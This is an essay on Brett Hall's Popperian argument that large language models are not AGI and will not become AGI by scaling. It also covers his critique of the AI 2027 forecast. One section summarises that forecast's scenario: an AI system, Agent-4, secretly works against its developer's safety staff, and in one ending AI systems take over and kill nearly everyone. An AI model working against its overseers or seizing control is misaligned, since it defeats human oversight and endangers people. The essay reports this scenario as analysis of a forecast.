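# Brett Hall's view that large language models are not AGI

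## Brett Hall and the theory of explanation behind his view

Brett Hall is an Australian science communicator who hosts ToKCast, a podcast on the philosophy of the physicist David Deutsch and of Karl Popper, whose work Deutsch builds on. Hall holds that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that scaling them by adding computing power, data and parameters will not make them AGI. He bases this view on a theory of how knowledge grows rather than on test scores. He infers from that theory what a mind must be able to do, and he does not find that ability in LLMs.

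Hall had meant to be an astronomer. In Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1* (2021), an interview with the entrepreneur and investor Naval Ravikant, he recalled picking up Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) in a bookshop and recognising his own ambitions in the first chapter. The notes to ToKCast list qualifications in physics and the philosophy of science, science and mathematics teaching, English-language teaching, and astronomy. According to a biography on Do Explain, Christofer Lövgren's podcast, he has also worked as a security guard, a science communicator with the University of New South Wales and an adviser to educational institutions. None of his degrees is in computer science, though his astronomy master's included projects in computational astrophysics.

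ToKCast is short for "Theory of Knowledge-Cast". Hall describes it as primarily about Deutsch's work, and he spends much of it reading from Deutsch's books and commenting on them. By May 2026 he had made 262 episodes. Ravikant came across the podcast while rereading Deutsch's second book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and brought Hall onto his own show in 2021. In January 2024 they interviewed Deutsch together for Ravikant's *The Deutsch Files I*. The three agree so closely that a listener can easily confuse who said what. In the notes to a May 2025 episode on AI, Hall credited Deutsch with many of the arguments and claimed only the errors as his own.

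### Conjecture and criticism

Induction supposedly derives general theories from repeated observations. For example, the sun rose yesterday and the day before, so it rises every day. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past observations, however many, don't guarantee the next one, and Popper concluded that science must work some other way. In Naval's *Science Is an Error-Correcting Mechanism* (2021), Ravikant asked Hall what is wrong with induction, and Hall gave the standard example of the black swan. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because a single black one would refute it.

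Popper also denied that people form theories by induction, and this denial matters more for AI. He argued that nobody can observe without a question in mind. To demonstrate this, he used to tell a lecture audience to observe, then wait for somebody to ask what to observe. Hall has extended the denial to machines, arguing on ToKCast in August 2025 that deep learning is not inductive either.

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge begins with a problem, which Deutsch describes in Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) as a clash between ideas. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory of gravity did not predict. Some guessed that an unseen planet was responsible and worked out how heavy it must be and where to look, but it was not there. Einstein's general relativity, another guess, accounted for the drift and survived further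 tests, including Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurement of starlight bending around the Sun. People guess, criticise their guesses, discard those that fail, and start again from whatever problem the surviving theory leaves. In Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2* (2021), Hall describes knowledge as a guess that has withstood attempts to refute it but never becomes certain.

In that interview he mainly criticized Bayesianism, the view that rational people hold theories with degrees of confidence and adjust them by Bayes' theorem: P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / P(E), where T is a theory and E the new evidence. Hall said that every experiment before 1919 agreed with Newton's theory, so a Bayesian would have been most confident in it just before it was refuted. This oversimplifies the history, because astronomers had known for sixty years by then that Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory. A Bayesian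 can also reply that high confidence in Newton's theory was reasonable because it was so nearly right.

The other half of Hall's objection is harder to answer. The formula can shift confidence among theories that somebody already has, but it cannot supply a new one. Deutsch (2019) makes the same point in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. The best reply is probably Ray Solomonoff's scheme of the 1960s, which gives some initial weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, so no computable theory is left out. But no real machine can run that scheme in full, and any practical system has to get its candidate theories from somewhere. Much of the later argument about LLMs is over whether a trained network can supply them.

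### What makes an explanation good

Testable theories are easy to invent. Hall uses an example from Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality*, the proposal that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. The proposal is testable but not worth testing, because it includes no mechanism, and when it fails its proponent can say that the dose should have been 1.1 kilograms. Deutsch therefore asks for more than testability. He defines an explanation as an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that each detail has a function and changing one spoils the whole.

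Deutsch's worked example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the seasons. (In the 2021 interviews, Ravikant tells it, not Hall.) In the Greek myth, Hades carries off Persephone, who must return to the underworld for part of every year. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves and lets the earth grow cold. The myth predicts winters, but a different god or a different bargain would predict them equally well. If a Greek traveller had reported a warm December in Australia, the storyteller could have said that Demeter sends the warmth to the far side of the world, and left the rest of the tale unchanged.

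The modern account of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round the Sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. At Sydney's latitude, 34 degrees south, the noon Sun stands 90 − 34 + 23.4 = 79.4 degrees above the horizon at the December solstice and 90 − 34 − 23.4 = 32.6 degrees above it at the June solstice. The sunlight on level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, which is 0.98 in December and 0.54 in June, so the ground gets about 80 per cent more at noon in December, and longer days widen the gap. At 34 degrees north the same figures hold with the months swapped. If we varied the account by making the tilt 10 degrees, the noon Sun at Sydney would range only between 66 and 46 degrees, which anyone could refute by measuring the shadow of a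 stick. Changing the tilt to suit one hemisphere would also change the figures for the other.

Prediction alone does not count as explanation, however accurate it is. Early in *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could submit a spaceship design and learn whether it would fly, but they would still need explanations to design it. Readers of Deutsch already have this distinction in mind when they consider a system trained to predict text.

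Not all new knowledge comes from explaining. Deutsch allows one source besides people, biological evolution. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he contrasted the bombardier beetle, which squirts boiling liquid at its enemies, with the campfire, which no species without explanations has ever made. Squirting cold water is already of some use to a beetle, and slightly warmer water is more useful, so selection can get to boiling by small steps. Evolution can't reach a campfire this way because each step has to be viable and half a campfire is useless, whereas a person can think through a series of useless ideas to reach a good one. The beetle also shows that a process without understanding can produce real novelty, so pointing to something new from a machine does not by itself refute Hall.

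### Universality, and why an AGI would be a person

Hall does not think AGI is impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, and Deutsch treats this as a fact about physics as well as mathematics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, Deutsch writes that a computer can in principle emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program does what a brain does, and AGI must be possible. Hall has also discussed on Do Explain why the brain must be a computer. In January 2024, he pressed Deutsch on why nobody calls a tree a computer, even though a computer can simulate a tree as well. Deutsch answered that a tree is not a general-purpose computer.

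In his case against LLMs, Hall denies only that present methods lead to the right program. His argument doesn't depend on a soul or any special property of living tissue. Deutsch is blunter in his essay, where he says the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that probabilistic models and some kinds of neural network were important advances. They were important as engineering, but Deutsch's complaint was that nobody yet knew what brains do when they create an explanation.

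Explanatory universality is a separate thesis, which holds that anything able to create explanations at all can in principle understand whatever can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defends it against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he argues, then those parts of reality are inexplicable, and claims about them are no better than claims about gods. Hall said much the same about incomprehensible aliens in December 2021. The thesis implies that a superintelligence could outpace people but could not have thoughts that people are unable to understand.

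The argument is weakest in the step from computational universality to explanatory universality. An ordinary laptop is computationally universal but explains nothing. A person who worked through an alien's reasoning by hand, one operation at a time, might not understand any of it. Understanding therefore requires the right program, and Deutsch has to add that such programs have no partial versions. In the book he offers this as a guess, because the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in humans.

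In a national literacy survey, more than a fifth of Americans could not manage tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged him with this result, asking whether all of those people could have invented quantum computing. Speaking of early humans in January 2024, Deutsch attributed such differences to memory and to a factor of two or five in efficiency, and considered neither essential. This explanation mostly restates the thesis and gives little support for it.

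Hall released *The Farthest Reaches* in parts on ToKCast from September 2025 and as an audiobook that November. In it, he applies explanatory universality to schooling, IQ, immigration, mental illness and, in one chapter, artificial intelligence. He thinks the idea may have as much reach as any other.

Deutsch and Hall call anything with explanatory universality a person, whatever its material, so an AGI would be a person. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess engine, which programmers improve by narrowing its search to the lines that lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn chess or decline to, and it could stop trying to win mid-game because another continuation looked more interesting. He argues that nobody could specify an AGI's correct output in advance, that making one would resemble raising a child, and that it would have a claim to full human rights. When the physicist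 Charles Bédard asked Hall what separates persons from everything else, Hall tied explanation to creativity and disobedience, since anyone who improves on general relativity must first refuse to accept some part of it.

### Two meanings of AGI

Hall uses "AGI" to mean a program that can create explanations as people do. Many others use it to mean a system that matches people at most tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* finds no consensus among experts and lists definitions compiled in a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, including ones based on human-level performance on cognitive tasks and on economically valuable work. The survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that speculation and hype have turned the term into a Rorschach test.

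A system that did every office job as well as the present staff would be AGI by the performance definition, but it might still be only a tool by Hall's definition. An AGI in Hall's sense might refuse to take the tests and so score zero. When a company announces that AGI is close and Hall replies that nobody has begun to build it, both may therefore be right by their own definitions. Their claims conflict over tasks that require a new explanation. Open problems in science and mathematics are the obvious candidates.

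Anyone can check whether a system meets the performance definition. Deutsch concedes that he has no test for his own definition, since a Turing test needs a judge who can think. Like Turing, he expects only that people will know an AGI when they see one. In January 2024 he said that creativity, knowledge and explanation are impossible to define, because a definition would confine them to a formal system. This is hard to reconcile with a philosophy in which theories must risk refutation. If nothing a model produced could ever count as an explanation, the claim that LLMs do not explain would be no better than the grass cure. However, Deutsch told Naval in 2023 that he would begin to take a chess program seriously if it said that it preferred tennis and wanted a body, provided nobody had put that into its specification.

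### How developers make an LLM

An LLM starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on a vast body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns as much grammar and arithmetic as helps it predict, without anyone programming them in. After this training, it can only continue a text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good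 answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

Since about 2024, developers have added a large stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at a problem, usually writing out long reasoning first. A checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. The successful solution need not appear in any human text. Developers then run the model in a loop with tools, as an agent. It can search the web, run code, read the error message and try again for hours, sometimes alongside many copies of itself. An agent that proposes something, tests it and discards it looks at least superficially like Popper's conjecture and criticism. But people chose the objective and the checker used in training, and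 Deutsch wrote in 2019 that anyone who wants an AGI will have to give up this technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

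## 2022 to 2024: the argument that chatbots recombine text and do not explain

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Hall took up the subject on ToKCast the following March. In one livestream he answered a question about "The Trouble with AI", an episode of Sam Harris's podcast. In another, on 16 March 2023, he discussed an article about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. *Ep 186*, released on 8 April, was his first full episode on AI after ChatGPT. Ravikant took part in the 90-minute episode, which covered ChatGPT, deep learning and neural networks, what was known about them, and where they were going.

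The reasoning is easier to follow in the Deutsch Files, because Naval Ravikant published transcripts that name each speaker. In the January 2024 conversation, Hall mostly asked questions and Deutsch answered them, while Ravikant argued the other side without believing it. None of the three dismissed the technology. Deutsch used ChatGPT many times a day and admitted he had thought a chatbot that good was decades away. He still said that it "never was intelligent" and that he could not see why anyone took it for a person.

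### The argument in five steps

Hall never laid his case out as a list in these conversations. Put in order, with the gaps filled, it runs as follows.

1. An AGI must be able to create explanations. Hall said this in January 2024, when he tied personhood to explanation, creativity and disobedience and said that ChatGPT lacked what a person has.
2. Data do not contain explanations. Hall argued this in September 2022, before ChatGPT, in an episode against Ayn Rand's theory of knowledge: what people call facts are conclusions they reach at the end of a long chain of interpretation. In January 2024 he applied it to machines, asking how a robot gathering data would know which data mattered.
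3. An LLM's training text and prompt fix its output. (Supplied to complete the argument. Hall asked only "who prompts it?", and Deutsch said that ChatGPT does nothing but respond to prompts.)
4. So an LLM creates no explanations. Deutsch put it as "I see no creativity", and Hall agreed.
5. More text and more computing power leave this unchanged. Hall's question about the robot covers the data. The point about computing power is Deutsch's, from February 2024.

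Neither Hall nor Deutsch calls this argument a proof. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Hall mentioned a journalist who had credited Deutsch with the claim that Popper proves AI can't be superintelligent. Deutsch disowned the claim and added that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI. That also applies to a proof that LLMs are not AGI, so the five steps are conjectures, and their strength depends on how well they can be defended against criticism.

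### Brains take inputs too

The claim that training text and prompt fix an LLM's output is the weakest of the five. It is not quite true, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities the network assigns, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Adding random numbers to the list of inputs would fix that. The larger problem is that if having its output fixed by inputs ruled out creativity in an LLM, it would rule it out in people too. Brains are also physical systems, and what a person writes follows from the state their brain started in and everything that has acted on it since. Hall accepts that brains work this way. One chapter of his August 2023 episode on knowledge and wealth is titled "Human Brains obey the Laws of Physics", and in the notes to a June 2024 episode he described how perfectly deterministic laws give rise to unpredictability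 for the people living under them.

Another claim in the August 2023 episode is that we cannot predict the output of a creative entity. That doesn't distinguish people from LLMs either, because developers can't predict what an LLM will write without running it. Deutsch dismissed the more common argument that ChatGPT must be creative because it did something its user did not expect.

Deutsch came closer to a workable distinction when he was talking about twins. In his example, a million people watch a documentary about Michael Faraday, and one of them decides to become an experimenter. Deutsch said the viewer created that effect, not the documentary, since it had no such effect on the others. On this account, the distinction depends on what a mind makes of its input. Hall would then have to say that an LLM makes nothing of its input, and that whatever it writes was already in the training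 text or comes from rearranging it. That claim is strong enough to support his conclusion, but it is nearly the same as the conclusion, so it needs its own evidence from LLMs.

Deutsch asked ChatGPT's image generator for a picture of Socrates sitting among his friends with the young Plato. He then asked it to seat Socrates lower and make Plato taller, with a wrestler's build. It drew Plato muscular and shirtless, and three or four more prompts did not get it to clothe him. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist would have understood the request. This is weak evidence for a permanent limit, because developers can fix such failures, and Deutsch acknowledged that his own prompting might have been at fault.

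His second example was arithmetic. Ravikant had reported a common argument for scaling, that a network first memorises sums and, with enough training, builds an internal circuit that really adds. Deutsch replied that ChatGPT does mathematics like a student who has practised for the test without getting the point, and that it is not learning to execute an algorithm. That was already wrong as a general claim about neural networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, which it first memorised. With further training it developed a method that nobody had programmed in. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles with the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. It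 could then also correctly answer the sums it had never seen.

So a trained network can hold more than a rearrangement of its examples, which refutes the charge of mere memorising. The experiment does not weaken the charge of not explaining, because an algorithm for adding is not an account of what addition is. Deutsch also complained that ChatGPT can recite a definition of multiplication without knowing what multiplication is.

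### Mixing old ideas

Many people think creativity is itself recombination. Isaac Asimov wrote in a 1959 essay, summarised in Farnam Street's *How Do People Get New Ideas?*, that new ideas come from combining things, and Steve Jobs thought the same. Jon Udell made a more careful version of this claim, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2024. Udell did not expect genuinely novel ideas from LLMs, but he thought that such ideas are very rare and that most creative acts are new combinations of known ideas. If he is right, a machine that only recombines could do most of what people call creative work.

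In February 2024 Ravikant wanted to reject for good the idea that "creativity is just mixing things together", but Deutsch replied that only the word "just" is false. He accepted that architects combine old ideas, and likewise that they are made of atoms. But if every idea were only a recombination of earlier ones, he said, everything in a skyscraper would already have existed when our ancestors were banging rocks together. Similarly, pterodactyls' ability to fly did not exist anywhere in their ancestors until it evolved. This concedes a good deal, because an LLM's output can then be new even if all its parts are old.

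Deutsch denies that anyone could find a great idea by searching through combinations. He said in January 2024 that *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere in the space of all hundred-page books, but that Darwin did not find it by searching that space and nobody could. The number of possible texts supports him. A single page of 1,500 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, can take 27¹⁵⁰⁰ forms, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had typed a trillion pages a second since the Big Bang, they would have produced about 10¹¹⁰ pages.

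An LLM searches far more narrowly than that. With an average loss of 2 per token, it gives a particular page of 300 tokens a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶¹. This is still tiny, but it is more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ times higher than in the previous case, and the page need not use Darwin's exact words. Ravikant similarly described human creativity as discarding huge regions of possibility before making a leap. It is unclear whether training narrows the search towards good new ideas or only towards pages that resemble old ones. Deutsch expected the latter. He guessed that ChatGPT, given a first sentence by Darwin, would write a page of good English that said nothing more than that sentence. He meant to try this, but any ordinary LLM has Darwin in its training text, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text written before 1858, when Darwin and Wallace announced natural selection.

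In this conversation, Hall said that a telescope on another planet might one day show asteroids being turned away from Earth, an effect that only explanatory creativity could account for. Cities are a more ordinary example, because people keep repairing buildings that weather would otherwise wear down like any other rock.

### Guessing, checking and who sets the problem

Deutsch's pterodactyl example raises a difficulty for Hall. Variation and selection produced new knowledge in the pterodactyl without anyone explaining anything, and reinforcement learning also varies attempts and keeps those that pass a check. The models Deutsch had used by January 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came before developers trained models this way on a large scale. Hall devoted an episode in May 2024 to how evolution and explanation are alike and how they differ, so he could answer that such a system might create knowledge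 as evolution does without explaining anything.

Deutsch contrasts the beetle with the campfire because explanation can leap over gaps that evolution cannot cross in small, viable steps. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with gaps. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows it 64 tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁶⁴, about one in 16,000, and if none does, there is no success to reinforce. But the checker marks only the finished answer, so the intermediate steps don't each have to be viable the way they do in evolution. The model can write down a useless idea, find the fault in it and try another.

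Those who think enough of this training could produce creativity itself can cite a theorem that some neural network approximates any continuous function as closely as one likes. The blog The Deep Dish reports an exchange on this with Ben Chugg of the Increments podcast. Its author is unmoved by the reply that such a result is not fundamentally impossible, because the same is true of a smashed coffee cup reassembling itself. That objection seems right as far as it goes. The theorem guarantees that the network exists but not that training will find it, just as the existence of Darwin's book among all possible books does not guarantee that a search will find it.

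Hall could also reply that people chose both the problem and the criterion. His question about who prompts the robot hints at this reply, which fits Popper's view that knowledge begins with a problem. But one of Deutsch's own examples counts against it. In February 2024, Deutsch illustrated creativity with Newton's anonymous solution of the brachistochrone problem, which asks for the curve down which a bead slides from one point to another in the least time. Newton's proof was creative even though Johann Bernoulli had set the problem as a public challenge and had also set the standard for a solution.

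Hall could answer that Newton was free to ignore Bernoulli or tell him the question was silly. He was, but that is a fact about Newton, not the proof. The reply supports Hall's claim that an LLM is not a person much better than it supports his claim that an LLM can't produce an explanation, and in these years he treated them as the same claim.

### Patel, and whether scale is enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, criticized the underlying theory in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. His essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI" argues that the universal explainer hypothesis is wrong because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. If ability comes in degrees, and better hardware explains the differences, then further hardware improvements might be enough to produce AGI. His critics call this idea the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis".

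Bruce Nielson answered Patel over three episodes of *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast based on the ideas of Popper and Deutsch, and contrasted Patel's view with Hall's. *Episode 53* covers Hall's position that all people have an equal capacity to learn and differ only in how interested they are in the knowledge society happens to value. This is a stronger claim than Deutsch's theory obviously requires. The hosts ask whether an experiment showing that some people learn faster would refute explanatory universality, or whether Hall's claim doesn't follow from it. In *Episode 54* they criticise Patel's alternative, though they credit him with admitting that it has problems, and Nielson makes the best case he can for Hall's argument that universality implies equal capacity.

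Hall has an answer about animals. He said in January 2024 that apes do fancy things without being creative, and he attributed this to "behaviour parsing", which in Deutsch's theory means copying a complicated action by picking out its parts and their order without knowing what they are for. His answer about people is poor. If interest explains every difference in learning, and nobody measures interest separately, then no result could count against the theory, and it has the same flaw as the grass cure with its adjustable dose. Hall's case against LLMs doesn't depend on this answer, though, because people could differ widely in speed and memory while all running the kind of program that LLMs lack.

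Patel's hypothesis also has a gap, because the fact that hardware matters among brains does not show that enlarging a text predictor will turn it into a brain. By December 2023 he had raised the question himself in the essay "Will scaling work?", which considers data bottlenecks and tests of generalisation, among other things. Gwern's *scaling hypothesis* describes an older, more confident version, the view that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at great scale. On this view, small networks with little data learn superficial patterns or memorise, and harder, richer problems force networks into real learning.

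Deutsch's answer is that AGI depends on knowing what program to write. In February 2024 he guessed that he could write an AGI on the computer he already owned if he knew how, so he was wary of proposals to regulate AGI that assume it needs enormous computing power. He is right that more hardware adds only speed and memory to a fixed program. But training is a search for programs. A bigger network trained for longer on more text ends up with different parameters, which make it a different program, just as the small network that learned to add became a different program when it stopped memorising. Hall and Deutsch therefore can't rule out scaling from the theory of computation alone. They need a reason why this kind of search never arrives at a program that explains. "Data do not contain explanations" is not a sufficient reason, since the data people work from do not contain them either.

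### What would count against Hall

Deutsch refused to define creativity because he thought a definition would confine it to a formal system, and he gave Gödel's incompleteness theorem as his example. He said a system that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce the theorem, because Gödel had to step outside them. This is mathematically mistaken. Those axioms are enough to prove that if they are consistent, there is a sentence they cannot prove, and Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of the theorem in 1986. Gödel needed creativity to think of the question and of the trick of coding statements as numbers. Deutsch may be right that no definition captures that creativity, but it doesn't follow that nobody can recognise it. He said himself that every mathematician recognised what Gödel had done.

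Disobedience is no easier to use as a test. Hall suggested in January 2024 that if OpenAI's programmers made a ChatGPT that refused to chat, it might very well be an AGI, and the programmers would throw it in the bin. Deutsch agreed that they would have no way to test it. When the image generator kept ignoring Deutsch's instructions about Plato, Hall joked that it was being disobedient, and Deutsch answered "If only". Deutsch had also ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and it tried to comply without understanding what he wanted. So a refusal is evidence of AGI only if the system has a reason for it, and an observer has to work out what that reason is.

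Deutsch offered the clearest test in the record. He said he would be wrong if LLMs proved the Riemann conjecture, and he predicted that they would prove neither it nor anything like it. Hall did not make the same offer, but he did accept that explanatory creativity could be recognized from outside. He said an astronomer could see it at work in deflected asteroids while knowing nothing about the minds responsible. By the same standard, an LLM would count against Hall's view if it produced a new, hard-to-vary explanation that solved an open problem, and if neither its training text nor its users had supplied the idea. Investigators can look into each of those conditions, though whether a user supplied the idea will often be disputed.

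Hall could decline the test by treating his view as philosophy, which people can criticise but not refute by experiment. *Episode 55* of The Theory of Anything discusses why Popper tied refutation to empirical theories when Deutsch extends criticism to all ideas, and a later episode discusses whether the universal explainer hypothesis is falsifiable. That defence may be fair for the thesis that people can understand whatever can be understood, but Hall cannot use it for the claim that LLMs only rearrange what people have already written, because that claim is about what particular machines will do.

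## 2025 to early 2026: his case against forecasts of imminent, dangerous AGI

In May 2025 Hall devoted five episodes of ToKCast, about three and a half hours, to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's text to make it engaging. Hall had mostly argued about what chatbots were in the earlier conversations, but now he had to argue about what later systems would become. That is awkward for him because he thinks nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

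### What AI 2027 predicts

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1, trained with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. In January 2027 Agent-2 makes that progress three times as fast as it would be without AI. In March Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, yet progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, partly because experiments need scarce computing power. OpenBrain develops a superhuman AI researcher in August and a system much better than the best person at every cognitive task in December.

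In September, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems take over and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. AI 2027 recommends neither ending as a plan.

AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder largely on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to AI 2027, the time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 models would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person years.

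A steady trend would fall far short of that. In March 2025 the best model managed tasks of about 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours after two years (six doublings, or 64 × 15 minutes). Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours, or 8,000 times 15 minutes, in the same two years would take 13 doublings, each in less than two months.

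The doubling time therefore has to shrink. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, 13 doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9¹³)/0.1, or about 30 months, compared with 52 if the doubling time stays at four months. With the shrinkage, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only 40 months, which is why Eli Lifland, a co-author, could discuss in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) when time horizons become infinite. The central date depends heavily on this assumed acceleration, and the authors had little more than a year of data at the faster pace to test it.

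### Hall's objections

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its structure from Hall's series. The author already agreed with Deutsch, borrowed many of Hall's examples and used an LLM to help with the prose, so the wording isn't Hall's. The post mainly accuses the forecasters of claiming to know what nobody can know yet. It adds that Darwin did not derive evolution from beak measurements, and compares the hope that minds will emerge from bigger networks with the old belief that maggots come from meat. Francesco Redi refuted that belief in 1668 by covering the meat to keep flies off, but nobody has done an equivalent experiment on scaling, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

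Hall also attributed cynical motives to the forecasters. The post rejects this but argues that regulation would protect the big laboratories however sincere its supporters were. The forecasters deny wanting to hype AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, which is hard to reconcile with cynicism. Motive should matter little to a follower of Popper anyway, since Popper held that people should judge a theory by how well it withstands criticism, not by where it came from.

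In his final episode on the forecast, Hall took up Kokotajlo's earlier attempt, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Kokotajlo had written a history of 2022, then written each later year to follow from the one before, up to 2026. He said he fully expected the world to diverge from his account quickly. *AI 2027* calls it surprisingly successful. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had anticipated models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also made mistakes, such as expecting AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Meta's Cicero had already finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

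On Popper's terms, this record does not support AI 2027, because inferring future success from past success is induction. But it does count against the claim that nobody can forecast technology. Hall could attribute the successes to luck, and one essay is too little evidence to settle whether they were.

### Prophecy and prediction

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Deutsch uses "prediction" for what follows from a good explanation, such as the date of an eclipse, and "prophecy" for claims about what is not yet knowable. He points out in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power, so they did not even consider it an unlikely source of energy for the coming century. He used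 the distinction against Martin Rees, who gave civilisation an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century.

The argument is sound for the content of discoveries, since anyone who could state tomorrow's theory would already have it. But it doesn't rule out forecasting a measured quantity that discoveries affect. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. It did so for decades, through inventions he could not have described. The best counterexample is probably chip clock speed, which also rose for decades but stalled around 2005 because faster chips overheated. Nobody could have told from the two curves alone which was about to stop. A forecaster therefore needs to explain why a trend should continue, as Deutsch would insist, but the explanation can be about money, computing power and the number of researchers.

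AI 2027 divides its own forecast at roughly the end of 2026. Up to then it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, so the charge of prophecy has little force. It calls what follows much less predictable and allows that progress in 2027 could be about five times slower or faster.

AI 2027 forecasts the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence by estimating how long people alone would need to reach each milestone, then shortening the estimate to account for AI's help. If people would need five years and AI makes the work ten times faster, it takes six months. But nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher, so the estimate for people alone is a guess about ideas that nobody has had. AI 2027 does name one idea behind Agent-3, letting a model think in long lists of numbers instead of words, which Meta researchers had tried in 2024. For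 Agent-4 it mentions only substantial algorithmic strides, and it says Agent-5 may be a completely new paradigm. Popper's argument therefore applies in full to Agent-4 and Agent-5.

The forecasters have since changed their dates. In December, Kokotajlo's organisation, AI Futures Project, published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Within months it had moved Kokotajlo's own median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forum post's objection is that correcting only the date keeps the mistaken assumption that the event is inevitable. A date that keeps moving resembles the grass cure with its adjustable dose. But the forecasters published the model behind each date and explained the changes, so critics can challenge their reasons.

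Hall's argument about prophecy also limits his own claims. If nobody can foresee a discovery, nobody can know that the one needed for AGI is far away. Deutsch accepted this in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", where he thought it plausible that a single idea stood between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Hall can consistently say that nobody has good grounds for expecting AGI in 2027, but to say that it will not arrive by then, he needs his separate argument that LLMs only recombine text.

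### Whether deep learning is inductive

Hall next argued that AI researchers misunderstand how science works. In *Deep learning is not inductive* (August 2025), he disputed the common claim that LLMs reason by induction and asked whether chatbots were really discovering new physics. He broadened the argument that autumn in "AI and Philosophy of Science", a talk for RatFest, a conference for admirers of Popper and Deutsch. In his ToKCast notes to the talk, he wrote that some version of Bayesian reasoning is "simply assumed" to be how AI will create knowledge. He saw this mistake in AI 2027, in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn of dangerous superintelligence, and among the accelerationists who want AI sooner.

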